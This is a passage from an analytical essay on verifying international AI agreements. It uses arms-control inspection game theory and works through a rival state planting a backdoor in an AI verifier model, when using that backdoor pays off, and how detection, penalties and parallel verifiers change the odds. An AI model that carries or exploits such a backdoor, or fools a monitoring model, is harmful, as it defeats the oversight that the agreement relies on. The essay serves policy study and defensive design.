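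Inspectors can also use the timing game to decide whether to inspect often or thoroughly. Suppose they want a violation at a store of 100 sealed casks to go undetected for no more than two quarters on average. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that one visit with 84 seal checks is enough. Two visits would need 50 checks each, or 100 in total, and three would need 46 each, or 138 in total. The single visit requires the fewest checks, but it takes seven hours and may not fit into a working day.

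All these results depend on a year-end stocktaking that is certain to reveal any violation. A backdoor may never face such a check. If it did, deterrence would be easy. A builder that gained 1 a year for ten years and was then certain to lose 90 would have no reason to cheat, even without earlier examinations.

Suppose instead that the final check reveals a violation only 20 percent of the time and that the earlier visit is useless. A state that cheats all year gains 4d and expects to lose 0.2b, so b has to be more than 20 times d instead of four times. If the final check succeeds only 2 percent of the time, b has to be more than 200 times d.

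### A deadline for discovery

With some violations, inspectors need to find out before the violator reaches its goal. The IAEA bases its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, these *critical times* range from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low enriched uranium.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) brought critical times into the study of deterrence. Its model has a fixed number of inspections and at most one violation. If the inspector does not detect the violation within the critical time, the violator wins, and no later discovery, even at a final stocktaking, changes that.

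In the smallest version, there are two periods, each as long as the critical time, and one inspection. The state can violate at the start of either period, and the inspector has to come at the end of the same period. Without false alarms, the inspector should choose each period with probability one half. If an inspection misses a violation with probability β, the chance of timely detection is (1 − β)/2, and the deterrence condition becomes

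(1 − β)/2 > g/(g + L).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, an inspection has to find more than 20 percent of violations to deter them. That is twice the basic threshold of 10 percent, because the inspector comes at the wrong time half the time. With one inspection in ten periods, even a perfect inspection would detect a violation in time with a probability of only 10 percent, which is not quite enough because the probability has to exceed the basic threshold.

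The time needed to process plutonium depends on chemistry and engineering, so inspectors can treat it as roughly constant. But a secret AI project might need less time every year, because chips are becoming more plentiful.

### Gan's model of an AI pause

The economist Gan (2026) studies such a shrinking deadline in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The model is a test for proposals such as Plan A, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes a five-year pause in AI development by the United States and China. In Gan's example, one country leads the other by six months. Both promise to stop improving their AI systems while they continue safety research, and either could secretly break the promise. Both have the same payoffs.

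| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and its rival keeps pausing | 3.2 |
| Both countries advance | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these payoffs from a value of 1 for survival and 4 for controlling the technology, then subtracts an amount for developing or pausing. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. If both pause, for instance, each expects half the value of control and loses 0.2 from the delay, so its payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

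The only penalty for a secret advance is that the rival ends its own pause. Both countries then race, and the violator gets 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it hoped for. This works only if the rival finds out within the response window. Evidence turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings per month, so the chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

A secret advance has a lower expected payoff than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement if the chance of timely discovery is above about 32 percent. The deterrence condition gives the same threshold. Compared with keeping the agreement, the violator gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 if the advance succeeds and loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if it is discovered in time, and 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) is about 32 percent.

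At the start of the pause, the lagging country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader made no progress. Catching up takes longer than six months because the lagging country learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less left to learn as it gets closer. When catching up takes 12 months, 0.032 findings per month are enough to deter a violation. At that rate, evidence of a violation would take 31 months to appear on average.

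Such light monitoring deters, but a country that advanced anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings per month, six times as many. A government that trusts Gan's payoffs may accept the lower rate, but one that fears its rival values control more than the model assumes would want the higher one.

### Whether the rival would respond

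A country that discovers a secret advance gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes its own development and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to resume is credible. This is an advantage over trade sanctions, which the recipient may prefer to waive once it has stopped using the verifier. In Gan's example, responding is also the better choice for the injured country.

The advantage disappears if a race is too dangerous. The payoffs assume a 40 percent risk of catastrophe when both countries advance, but the risk is 80 percent in Gan's simulation of the underlying scenario. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so no amount of monitoring would deter its rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after about six months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement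 can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

### The limit set by monitoring costs

Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together yields a payoff 1.5 higher than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At the start of the pause, monitoring at that rate would give a 49 percent chance of timely discovery. That is more than deterrence requires, but holding a violator's chance of success to 10 percent would take more monitoring than the countries would accept.

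The required monitoring also increases over time. In the model, both countries' computing power doubles every six months even while they pause. A secret project that starts later therefore catches up in less time, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff of pausing after monitoring costs |
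|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement stops being worth its cost when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9. Plan A's pause would last more than three times as long. Other assumptions give very different dates.

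| Change in the assumptions | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |
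| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The effect of a two-month delay shows why a recipient has to prepare its response before it discovers anything. A 1989 US assessment, which Gan cites, similarly distinguished three steps for a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons: collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. All three have to fit into the response window. In the INF dispute, the United States took about six years after Russia's first flight test to reach a formal finding.

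The window shrinks in this model only because computing power grows. An agreement that also froze the number and quality of chips would keep the window constant, but it would be much more intrusive, and a secret stock of chips would undermine it.

### What Gan's numbers can support

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a pause would last. The result that the window shrinks as computing power grows is more robust because it does not depend on the payoffs.

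The model also makes the strong assumption that a country has lost its position once its rival overtakes it. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that advances from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. In that case, the secret advance is decisive only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead, for example militarily, before the leader recovers.

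When the verifier may be compromised, the leader may be the more worrying violator, because the country with the best models is the most likely to build the verifier. Gan simply assumes a 12-month window against a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks, and a year's progress at full speed would be decisive, the agreement can hold only until month 12.4.

Gan assumes that every finding is true and that the violator cannot stop the evidence from appearing. False findings would make the agreement harder to sustain, and a backdoor would suppress true ones. Suppose half of the expected findings depend on the verifier and a backdoor removes them. The chance of timely discovery at the start of the pause then falls from 32 to 17 percent, and a secret advance has a payoff of about 2.8, compared with 2.5 for compliance. A recipient that believed all its instruments were working would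 still think it had deterred its rival.

### A backdoor that waits

A secret project in Gan's model has to run for months before it overtakes anyone, whereas a backdoor can stay idle until its builder needs it. The backdoor therefore resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to act later. However, someone may discover the backdoor while the builder waits.

In the running example, the examination before acceptance and each of the ten years of use have a 2 percent chance of exposing the backdoor. Suppose the builder uses it once, after two years, and immediately receives the whole gain of 10. The recipient has had three opportunities to find it by then, so the probability of discovery in time is

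1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6 percent.

The probability of discovery over the whole ten years is still 20 percent, but about 14 of those 20 percentage points are now for discovery that comes too late to stop the builder.

How much this matters depends on whether the recipient can still punish the builder afterwards. Assume that the recipient can prove intent after every discovery, and that proof leads to punishment as long as the builder is within reach, so a = r = 1. If a late discovery still brings the full penalty, planting the backdoor has an expected payoff of

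0.941 × 10 − 0.199 × 90 ≈ −8.5.

This is only slightly better for the builder than the −10 of the original example. The builder now keeps its gain after a late discovery, as a caught cheater does in the weakest version of covert security, but the penalty is nine times the gain.

If success puts the builder beyond punishment, only the first three opportunities count, and the expected payoff is

0.941 × 10 − 0.059 × 90 ≈ +4.1.

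The total probability of discovery is twice the basic threshold in both cases, but it deters the builder only in the first.

| Backdoor used | Probability of discovery before use | Payoff if late discovery is fully punished | Payoff if success prevents punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after acceptance | 2% | −8.1 | 8.0 |
| After 2 years | 6% | −8.5 | 4.1 |
| After 4 years | 10% | −8.9 | 0.4 |
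| After 5 years | 11% | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| After 10 years | 20% | −9.9 | −9.9 |

A builder that expects to escape punishment by succeeding would therefore plant a backdoor if it could use the backdoor within about four years. If it had to wait longer, the risk of waiting would outweigh a gain of 10.

Many real cases would fall between the two columns of payoffs. For example, a successful builder may be stronger than before but still depend on foreign trade. If the backdoor is used after two years, planting it becomes the worse choice once a late discovery has at least a 33 percent chance of bringing the full penalty. Punishment after the fact does not have to be certain to deter the builder, but the builder must expect a substantial risk of it.

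This margin disappears if proof and punishment are uncertain to begin with. When a and r are both 50 percent, planting has a payoff of about 4.9 even if late discoveries are punished as often as early ones, and 8.1 if success prevents punishment.

### Decisive gains

A builder that expects one use of the backdoor to put it beyond punishment probably also values that use at more than 10. Suppose the gain is 100 and the penalty is still 90. The basic threshold then rises to

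100/(100 + 90) ≈ 53 percent.

A 20 percent chance of discovery falls far short of this. Even if every discovery came in time and led to punishment, planting would have an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 90 = 62, and the penalty would have to exceed 400 to deter the builder. If only the 6 percent chance of discovery in the first two years counts, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,600.

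It is hard to see what such a penalty would be. A state can lose only what it has, and only if the recipient's side is willing to take it away. The threat of war might be severe enough, but the builder may doubt that anyone would start one over a fault in a computer model.

A large gain also makes it worthwhile to wait for an opportunity that may never come. Suppose the builder plants a backdoor that it can use only at the end of the ten years, and only if a decisive opportunity has arisen by then. An unused backdoor brings no gain but still leads to the penalty if the recipient finds it. If the opportunity arises with probability q, planting has an expected payoff of about 80q − 18, which is positive when q is above roughly 22 percent. With a gain of 10, planting would not be worthwhile even if the opportunity were certain.

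The builder might try to limit its risk by using a later update to remove an unused backdoor. This would reduce the risk of someone noticing the backdoor in daily use, but a recipient that keeps every version could still find it in an old copy.

Nobody knows whether a hidden advance in AI could bring a decisive gain. The recipient might recover its position, as the leader eventually does in Gan's simulation, or the violator's advantage might be too small to protect it from its rival and the rival's allies. As with the chance of discovery, the builder acts on what it believes, so a government that wrongly expects a decisive gain will take the same risk as one that is right.

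The recipient has some influence over the timing, and searching before acceptance is especially valuable because any backdoor found then is found before its first use. If the initial examination found 10 percent of backdoors instead of 2 percent, the chance of discovery within the first two years would rise from 6 to 14 percent. Even if success prevented all later punishment, planting would then have a payoff of about −3.6 with a gain of 10, but still about +74 with a gain of 100.

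## Deciding whether to accept the verifier

A builder may plant a backdoor whatever the penalty if it expects a decisive gain or feels sure that nobody will ever find the backdoor. An intelligence agency acting without its government's knowledge may do the same. The recipient cannot tell from outside whether it faces such a builder, so it has to decide how much of this risk it can accept.

### The acceptance condition

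Write u for the chance that the available penalties do not deter the builder and that it has planted a backdoor. Let V be the value to the recipient of an agreement with an honest verifier, and D the harm from a compromised one. Having no agreement is worth 0. Discovering a backdoor before it does harm is also worth 0, because the recipient can withdraw and is back where it started. The recipient gains V with probability 1 − u and loses D with probability u(1 − p), so it should accept the verifier if

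(1 − u)V > u(1 − p)D,

which is the same as u < V/(V + (1 − p)D).

Suppose V is 20 and D is 200. If the recipient has no chance of finding a backdoor, the highest tolerable u is 20/220, or 9.1 percent. If it has a 20 percent chance, the limit rises to 20/180, or 11.1 percent. A 20 percent chance of finding a backdoor is twice what deterrence requires in the running example, but it raises the tolerable risk by only two percentage points.

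An examination therefore helps mainly by changing what builders do. Suppose a builder has a 25 percent chance of planting a backdoor if it expects no examination and a 5 percent chance if it expects one. To separate deterrence from detection, the table includes an examination that the recipient keeps secret, which cannot deter anyone, and a sham examination that the builder believes is real but that finds nothing.

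| Examination | Chance of a backdoor | Chance of finding it | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% | −35 |
| Secret | 25% | 20% | −25 |
| Sham | 5% | 0% | 9 |
| Announced and real | 5% | 20% | 11 |

If the recipient examines the verifier in secret, the verifier remains unacceptable, whereas pretending to examine it is almost as good as a real examination. However, the recipient would struggle to keep up the pretense for long, and would have no protection against a builder that saw through it.

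The p in the acceptance condition counts only discoveries made before the harm. With a 2 percent chance of discovery at each opportunity and a backdoor the builder uses after two years, p is about 6 percent, and the limit on u is 9.6 percent. False alarms also lower the limit. If the examination finds 20 percent of backdoors but also rejects 10 percent of honest verifiers, the limit falls from 11.1 to 10.1 percent. If it rejects 20 percent of honest verifiers, the limit is back at 9.1 percent, because honest and backdoored verifiers are then rejected at the same rate.

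### What a clean examination adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, also shows that a clean result changes little, as in the earlier example with a suspicion of 30 percent. If the examination finds one backdoor in five and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers a suspicion of 20 percent only to 0.16/0.96, or 16.7 percent.

That is still too high. After the examination, the recipient has no further chance of discovery in this example, so the limit is 9.1 percent. The two limits agree because a recipient that starts at 11.1 percent ends at 9.1 percent after a clean result.

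An examination would have to find 60 percent of backdoors for a clean result to lower a suspicion of 20 percent to 9.1 percent. Five independent examinations that each find 20 percent would also be enough if all were clean, but tests of the same model usually are not independent. A single clean result from a check that finds 90 percent, a rate inspectors can achieve with seals on casks, would lower the suspicion to 2.4 percent.

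### Adequate and effective verification

Governments have long had to decide how much uncertainty to accept in arms control. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, US officials considered a treaty *adequately verifiable* if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes how the Reagan administration rejected this standard in the 1980s. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union might violate provisions even when this created no military risk, and that the United States would suffer politically if it seemed to tolerate violations. Their standard of *effective verification* also covered lesser violations, including those that called only for a political response. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* links the change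 to a greater emphasis on on-site inspection.

In practice the two standards were close, at least when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Woolf quotes Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser, telling senators in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would notice a militarily meaningful deployment. An official in the 1970s could have described SALT the same way.

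The difference matters more for a backdoor. A backdoor that the builder has planted but never used has done no military harm, so adequate verification does not require the recipient to find it. Effective verification does require this, because planting the backdoor is already a violation. An examination will probably miss a skilled builder's backdoor, so a rival's verifier is unlikely to meet the effective standard. It might meet the adequate one if other sources, such as satellites or defectors, would reveal any serious breach in time.

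Both standards leave room for judgment about the other side's motives. The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia contained no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it, and that the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's. In terms of the acceptance condition, he thought both u and D were small. Few officials would say that about a rival's secret AI project. By contrast, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US think tank, argues that a treaty including China and small mobile weapons would need stricter verification than the 2010 New START treaty.

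Technical evidence alone cannot settle whether verification is adequate. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from seismology, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

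Evidence can prove a violation but never complete compliance, so opponents of an agreement can always point to some way of cheating that inspectors have not ruled out. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the mid-1980s, cites an analysis of the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Many of the officials who made the claim opposed any such ban. This tactic is harder to use if the recipient states its V, D and tolerable u before it examines the verifier, though critics can still dispute the numbers.

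Iklé's worry about what follows detection also applies to the recipient's own government. Woolf reports that many critics of the Cold War treaties shared this worry, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington still avoids acting on violations in order to protect the negotiating process. If the recipient's government would withdraw a suspect verifier only half the time, a 20 percent chance of discovery counts as 10 percent in the acceptance condition, and the limit on u falls from 11.1 to 10 percent.

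### Transparency and security

More access would give the recipient more assurance, but it would also make the inspected state more vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this vulnerability explains why states so seldom limit their weapons. In their model, one state can arm secretly and another can monitor it. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Suppose inspectors need access to ten sites to deter cheating, but the monitoring state could plan a successful attack after they have seen seven. No agreement can then satisfy both states, although both would be better off without an arms race.

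Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Iraqi agency responsible for concealing the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have exposed Saddam's security arrangements. High-level US officials read the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

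A recipient could make the same mistake about a builder that withholds its training records. Suppose 90 percent of builders with a backdoor would refuse to share them, but 70 percent of honest builders would refuse too, to protect their methods. A refusal would then raise the recipient's estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 20 percent to only about 24 percent.

States have reached agreements where they could avoid or reduce the conflict between transparency and security. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build where spies could easily see them. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would show how poorly prepared it was. In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later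 devised a sensor for use at a single missile plant. The sensor could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

An AI verifier that reports only whether code breaks a rule could work like that sensor. But the same conflict then arises over whose model to use, since a rival's model may leak secrets and the inspected state's own model may contain a backdoor.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the security cost, states could always reach a deal, because enough access would make detection certain. Other scholars had objected that inspectors in Iraq could never prove that no weapons program existed. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible facility continuously, at a small cost compared with war. This reply is reasonable for buildings but does not carry over to neural networks, because an examiner who can read every weight may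 still miss a backdoor. A recipient can therefore lack assurance even when the builder has no secrets to protect.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) extends the theory to new technology. It finds that satellites and other tools that work without the other side's consent make agreements easier, because they expose only what the other side was already exposing. Tools that need consent help only if the monitored state can confirm that they collect only the agreed information. A recipient that supplies its own model therefore faces the same dilemma as one that publishes its tests, because showing how the model judges code would reassure the builder but also help the builder evade the model.

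Others put politics first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the problem of verification without espionage matters only once two states are willing to make a deal. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to a New Books Network summary, finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make agreements possible and affects how intrusive their verification is. Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic opposition matters, but trace its strength to the same conflict. Hawks can block an agreement because neither state will allow monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

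Daley expects AI to make this worse. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival uncertain, and opponents at home use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI does not end the cycle, because a system better at detecting forbidden training is also better at inferring secrets from harmless-looking records. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state must also consider what future systems could infer from the data it hands over today.

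### Who builds the verifier

If a rival's verifier is too risky, the recipient can refuse the agreement, insist on its own verifier, or build one jointly with the rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines these choices for a simpler device, a security processor attached to an AI chip that would certify how the chip had been used.

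The states could start from an existing design and have international experts review it. This is quick, but a designer may already have planted a weakness too subtle for reviewers to see. A joint design from scratch would make planting one harder, because the partners would have to justify every choice to each other, and a choice with no good justification would stand out. If the states cannot cooperate even this much, each bloc could make its own processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock itself whenever the two gave different answers. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it as well. The states would still need a tamper-proof enclosure that both trusted, perhaps several nested enclosures from different blocs.

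Even if the verifier's design is sound, a saboteur may have altered the finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest dismantling and testing about one finished device in 1,000. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. If the saboteur had altered only ten, the chance would be 1 percent, and a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

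Not all of this transfers to a verifier that reads code. Engineers choose each part of a processor and can explain it, but nobody chooses the individual weights of a neural network, so partners in a joint project would have to agree on the training code and data and watch the training together. The more advanced state would then also be teaching its rival how to build a better model. Running verifiers in parallel is harder too, because two language models will often disagree about a piece of code for innocent reasons, whereas two processors with the same specification should always agree. Stopping all work at every disagreement would be intolerable, so human inspectors would have to settle the disputed cases, and they would need permission to see the code.

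Parallel verifiers are still attractive because the recipient's model can be useful without being as good as the builder's. The next table compares the options for a recipient that puts u at 15 percent, which is too high to accept the rival's verifier as it stands. V is 20 and D is 200 unless the table gives other values. Examining any verifier that the rival helped to build has a 20 percent chance of finding a backdoor in time. The other figures are invented.

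| Option | Assumption | Value to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | | 0 |
| Rival's verifier with full duties | | −7 |
| Recipient's own, weaker verifier | It catches 40% of hidden breaches in time | −1 |
| Both verifiers in parallel | The recipient's still catches 40% | 2.6 |
| Joint construction | u falls to 5%, and sharing methods costs the recipient 3 | 8 |
| Rival's verifier with narrow duties | V falls to 10 and D to 40 | 3.7 |

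The recipient's own verifier does badly here because the table assumes a builder that penalties can't deter, which will break the limits whichever verifier is used. A 40 percent chance of catching each breach would be ample against a builder that penalties can deter. The builder might also learn to write code that fools the weaker model, which would make 40 percent an overestimate.

Joint construction ranks first only because its assumed cost is low. If sharing methods cost the recipient more than 7.3, a rival's verifier with narrow duties would be better. The table also leaves out the builder, who must consent to whichever option the recipient prefers. A builder with a large lead may reject both joint construction and the recipient's model, leaving the recipient to choose between the builder's verifier and no agreement.

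### Limiting the stakes

A recipient in that position can still change what depends on the verifier. In the example with narrow duties, the agreement is worth half as much, but a backdoor does only a fifth of the harm. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the highest tolerable u rises from 11.1 percent to 23.8 percent (10/42).

Giving the verifier narrow duties also reduces what the builder can gain from a backdoor. A backdoor worth 100 in a verifier that guards the whole agreement might be worth only 10 in one that screens routine code, so a penalty of 90 would be far too small to deter the first but enough to deter the second. The smaller gain lowers u, so the figure of 3.7 in the table is probably too pessimistic.

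In arms control, negotiators have often kept the stakes low by choosing what to limit. SALT counted missile launchers rather than warheads because satellites could see launchers and the Soviet Union refused the inspections needed to count warheads. In a 1985 note, someone at the CIA asked why anyone dealing with a hostile and secretive state would want limits so sweeping that they required on-site inspection. Coe and Vaynman write that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less under the higher limit.

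For an AI agreement, the states could rely on physical instruments as much as possible. Scher and Thiergart favor limits on how fast data can enter or leave small groups of chips, for instance groups of 128. Such a group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not efficiently be used in a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code. An AI verifier would then only have to judge what the hardware limits could not prevent, so a backdoor in it would conceal less.

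The recipient can also limit how it uses a clean report. A verifier might sort code for human inspectors, who would also receive some randomly chosen files regardless of what it reports. A clean report should never be the only basis for an irreversible step, such as dismantling the recipient's own data centers. If the recipient keeps the means to resume development quickly, it can recover some of its losses from a hidden breach, which keeps D lower.

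These limits can erode without anyone changing the treaty. If a verifier reports no violations for five years, the recipient's government may cut its human inspectors and close its reserve laboratories. D then rises, even though the verifier's formal duties have not changed. A builder with an unused backdoor would have good reason to wait for these cuts before using it.

### Current proposals for AI agreements

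Most recent proposals for AI agreements would rely on controlling chips, so the question of who builds an AI verifier hardly arises in them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and sorts their measures by purpose. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include protection for whistleblowers, but none of the paper's categories is an AI system that judges compliance. The paper finds that the proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on new chips and hidden facilities. Where monitoring leaves doubt, inspectors could have the hardware switched off and check that it stays off, without trusting anyone's AI model.

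Such measures work less well as violations require less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. They conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first task to become infeasible. An AI verifier would not fill this gap, because it can read only the code it is given.

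The proposals are less detailed about what happens after a finding. Koopmanschap and Barten leave institutions and penalties out of their comparison. In their account of how to protect the hardware, Aarne and Petrie assume that some form of retaliation will deter any attack that inspectors can detect. A paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, which studies nuclear reductions, separates the question of who decides whether an activity is illegal from the question of whether anyone can detect it. Deciding whether a backdoor is illegal requires judging the intent behind it.

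Daley goes further than most, giving an example in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A technical secretariat that both governed would compare records of chip use with chip inventories, and could request access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach. The two states would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or the suspension of market access. Before negotiating positions hardened, they would also test the instruments together to find out what each can detect and what information it leaks.

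This bargain keeps the stakes fairly low because it gives each side warning of the other's progress without capping that progress. A state that failed to detect an undeclared run would lose some warning time, but it would not have stopped its own development in the meantime. Daley assumes that both governments want such a bargain and does not claim to show it. He grants that a leading state would have no incentive to join if it expected a lasting and decisive advantage. The leading state is also the one most likely to have a verifier to offer.
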